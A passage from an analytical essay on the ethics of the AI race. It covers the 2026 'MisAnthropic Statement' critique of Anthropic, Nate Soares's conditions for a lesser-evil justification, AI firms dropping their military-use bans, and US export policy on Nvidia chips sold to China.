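On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include several moral philosophers, among them McMahan, who set the demanding standards for lesser-evil justifications discussed earlier.

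*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

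The charge about investors is the most damaging if accurate, because it would mean the company profits from what it calls dangerous. The word "quietly" is less fair as a description of how Anthropic weakened its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, but it published the new policy with a long explanation the same day. The signatures are also hard to interpret as support for slowing down. Some signatories want AI development to stop, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want it to go as fast as possible, and a few work for or founded other AI companies.

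Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than others. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances". This is a good addition to the usual conditions for a lesser-evil justification, because a person who sincerely regrets having to race should be working to bring about the conditions under which racing is no longer justified. By that standard, Amodei's proposals for legislation and talks with China count in his favour, and the dispute is about whether he is doing nearly enough.

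Soares also objects to how Amodei describes the danger. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei should explain what lowered his estimate if it has fallen; otherwise, he is leaving out the reason racing needed a justification.

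Critics have also noticed that AI companies changed their policies on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The new policy is not necessarily an excuse, since someone could start a company to help defend democracies. But it is much closer to Amodei's hope for a coalition of democracies with military superiority than to OpenAI's original aim of empowering individuals.

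### Selling chips to the rival

Chip policy is a better guide than official statements to whether Washington believes a Chinese victory would be a disaster. Saying so is easy, but refusing to sell China advanced chips costs money and annoys powerful companies.

The record before November 2026 does not fit the strongest warnings. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. It reversed the halt three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department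 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). But Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying American chips, so the small number is poor evidence of American restraint.

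The November 2026 rule fits the warnings much better. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The Commerce Department used a procedure that let it skip the usual public consultation. The rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as chips they buy. However, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached China, according to a research firm's estimate in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

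Enforcement will show how serious the government is. House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The government may also want to use the chip access rule to bargain with China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rule came just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi in Asia. Trading it for soybean purchases, rather than for a verifiable limit on Chinese AI, would be inconsistent with fearing a Chinese victory.

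Officials can sincerely defend some chip sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and each chip Nvidia sells there replaces one Huawei would have sold. This argument is sensible if AI is an important industry in which the United States wants to stay ahead, but it makes little sense if the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Nobody who believed Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" would have approved H200 sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

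Inconsistency does not prove that the threat is unreal, or that anyone in government is lying, since a government contains many people who disagree. Anthropic has been more consistent. It opposed chip sales to China and, in September 2025, stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, at some cost to itself. Still, a government that asks its citizens and the rest of the world to accept a risk of catastrophe to keep China from winning should be willing to give up some chip sales for the same purpose.
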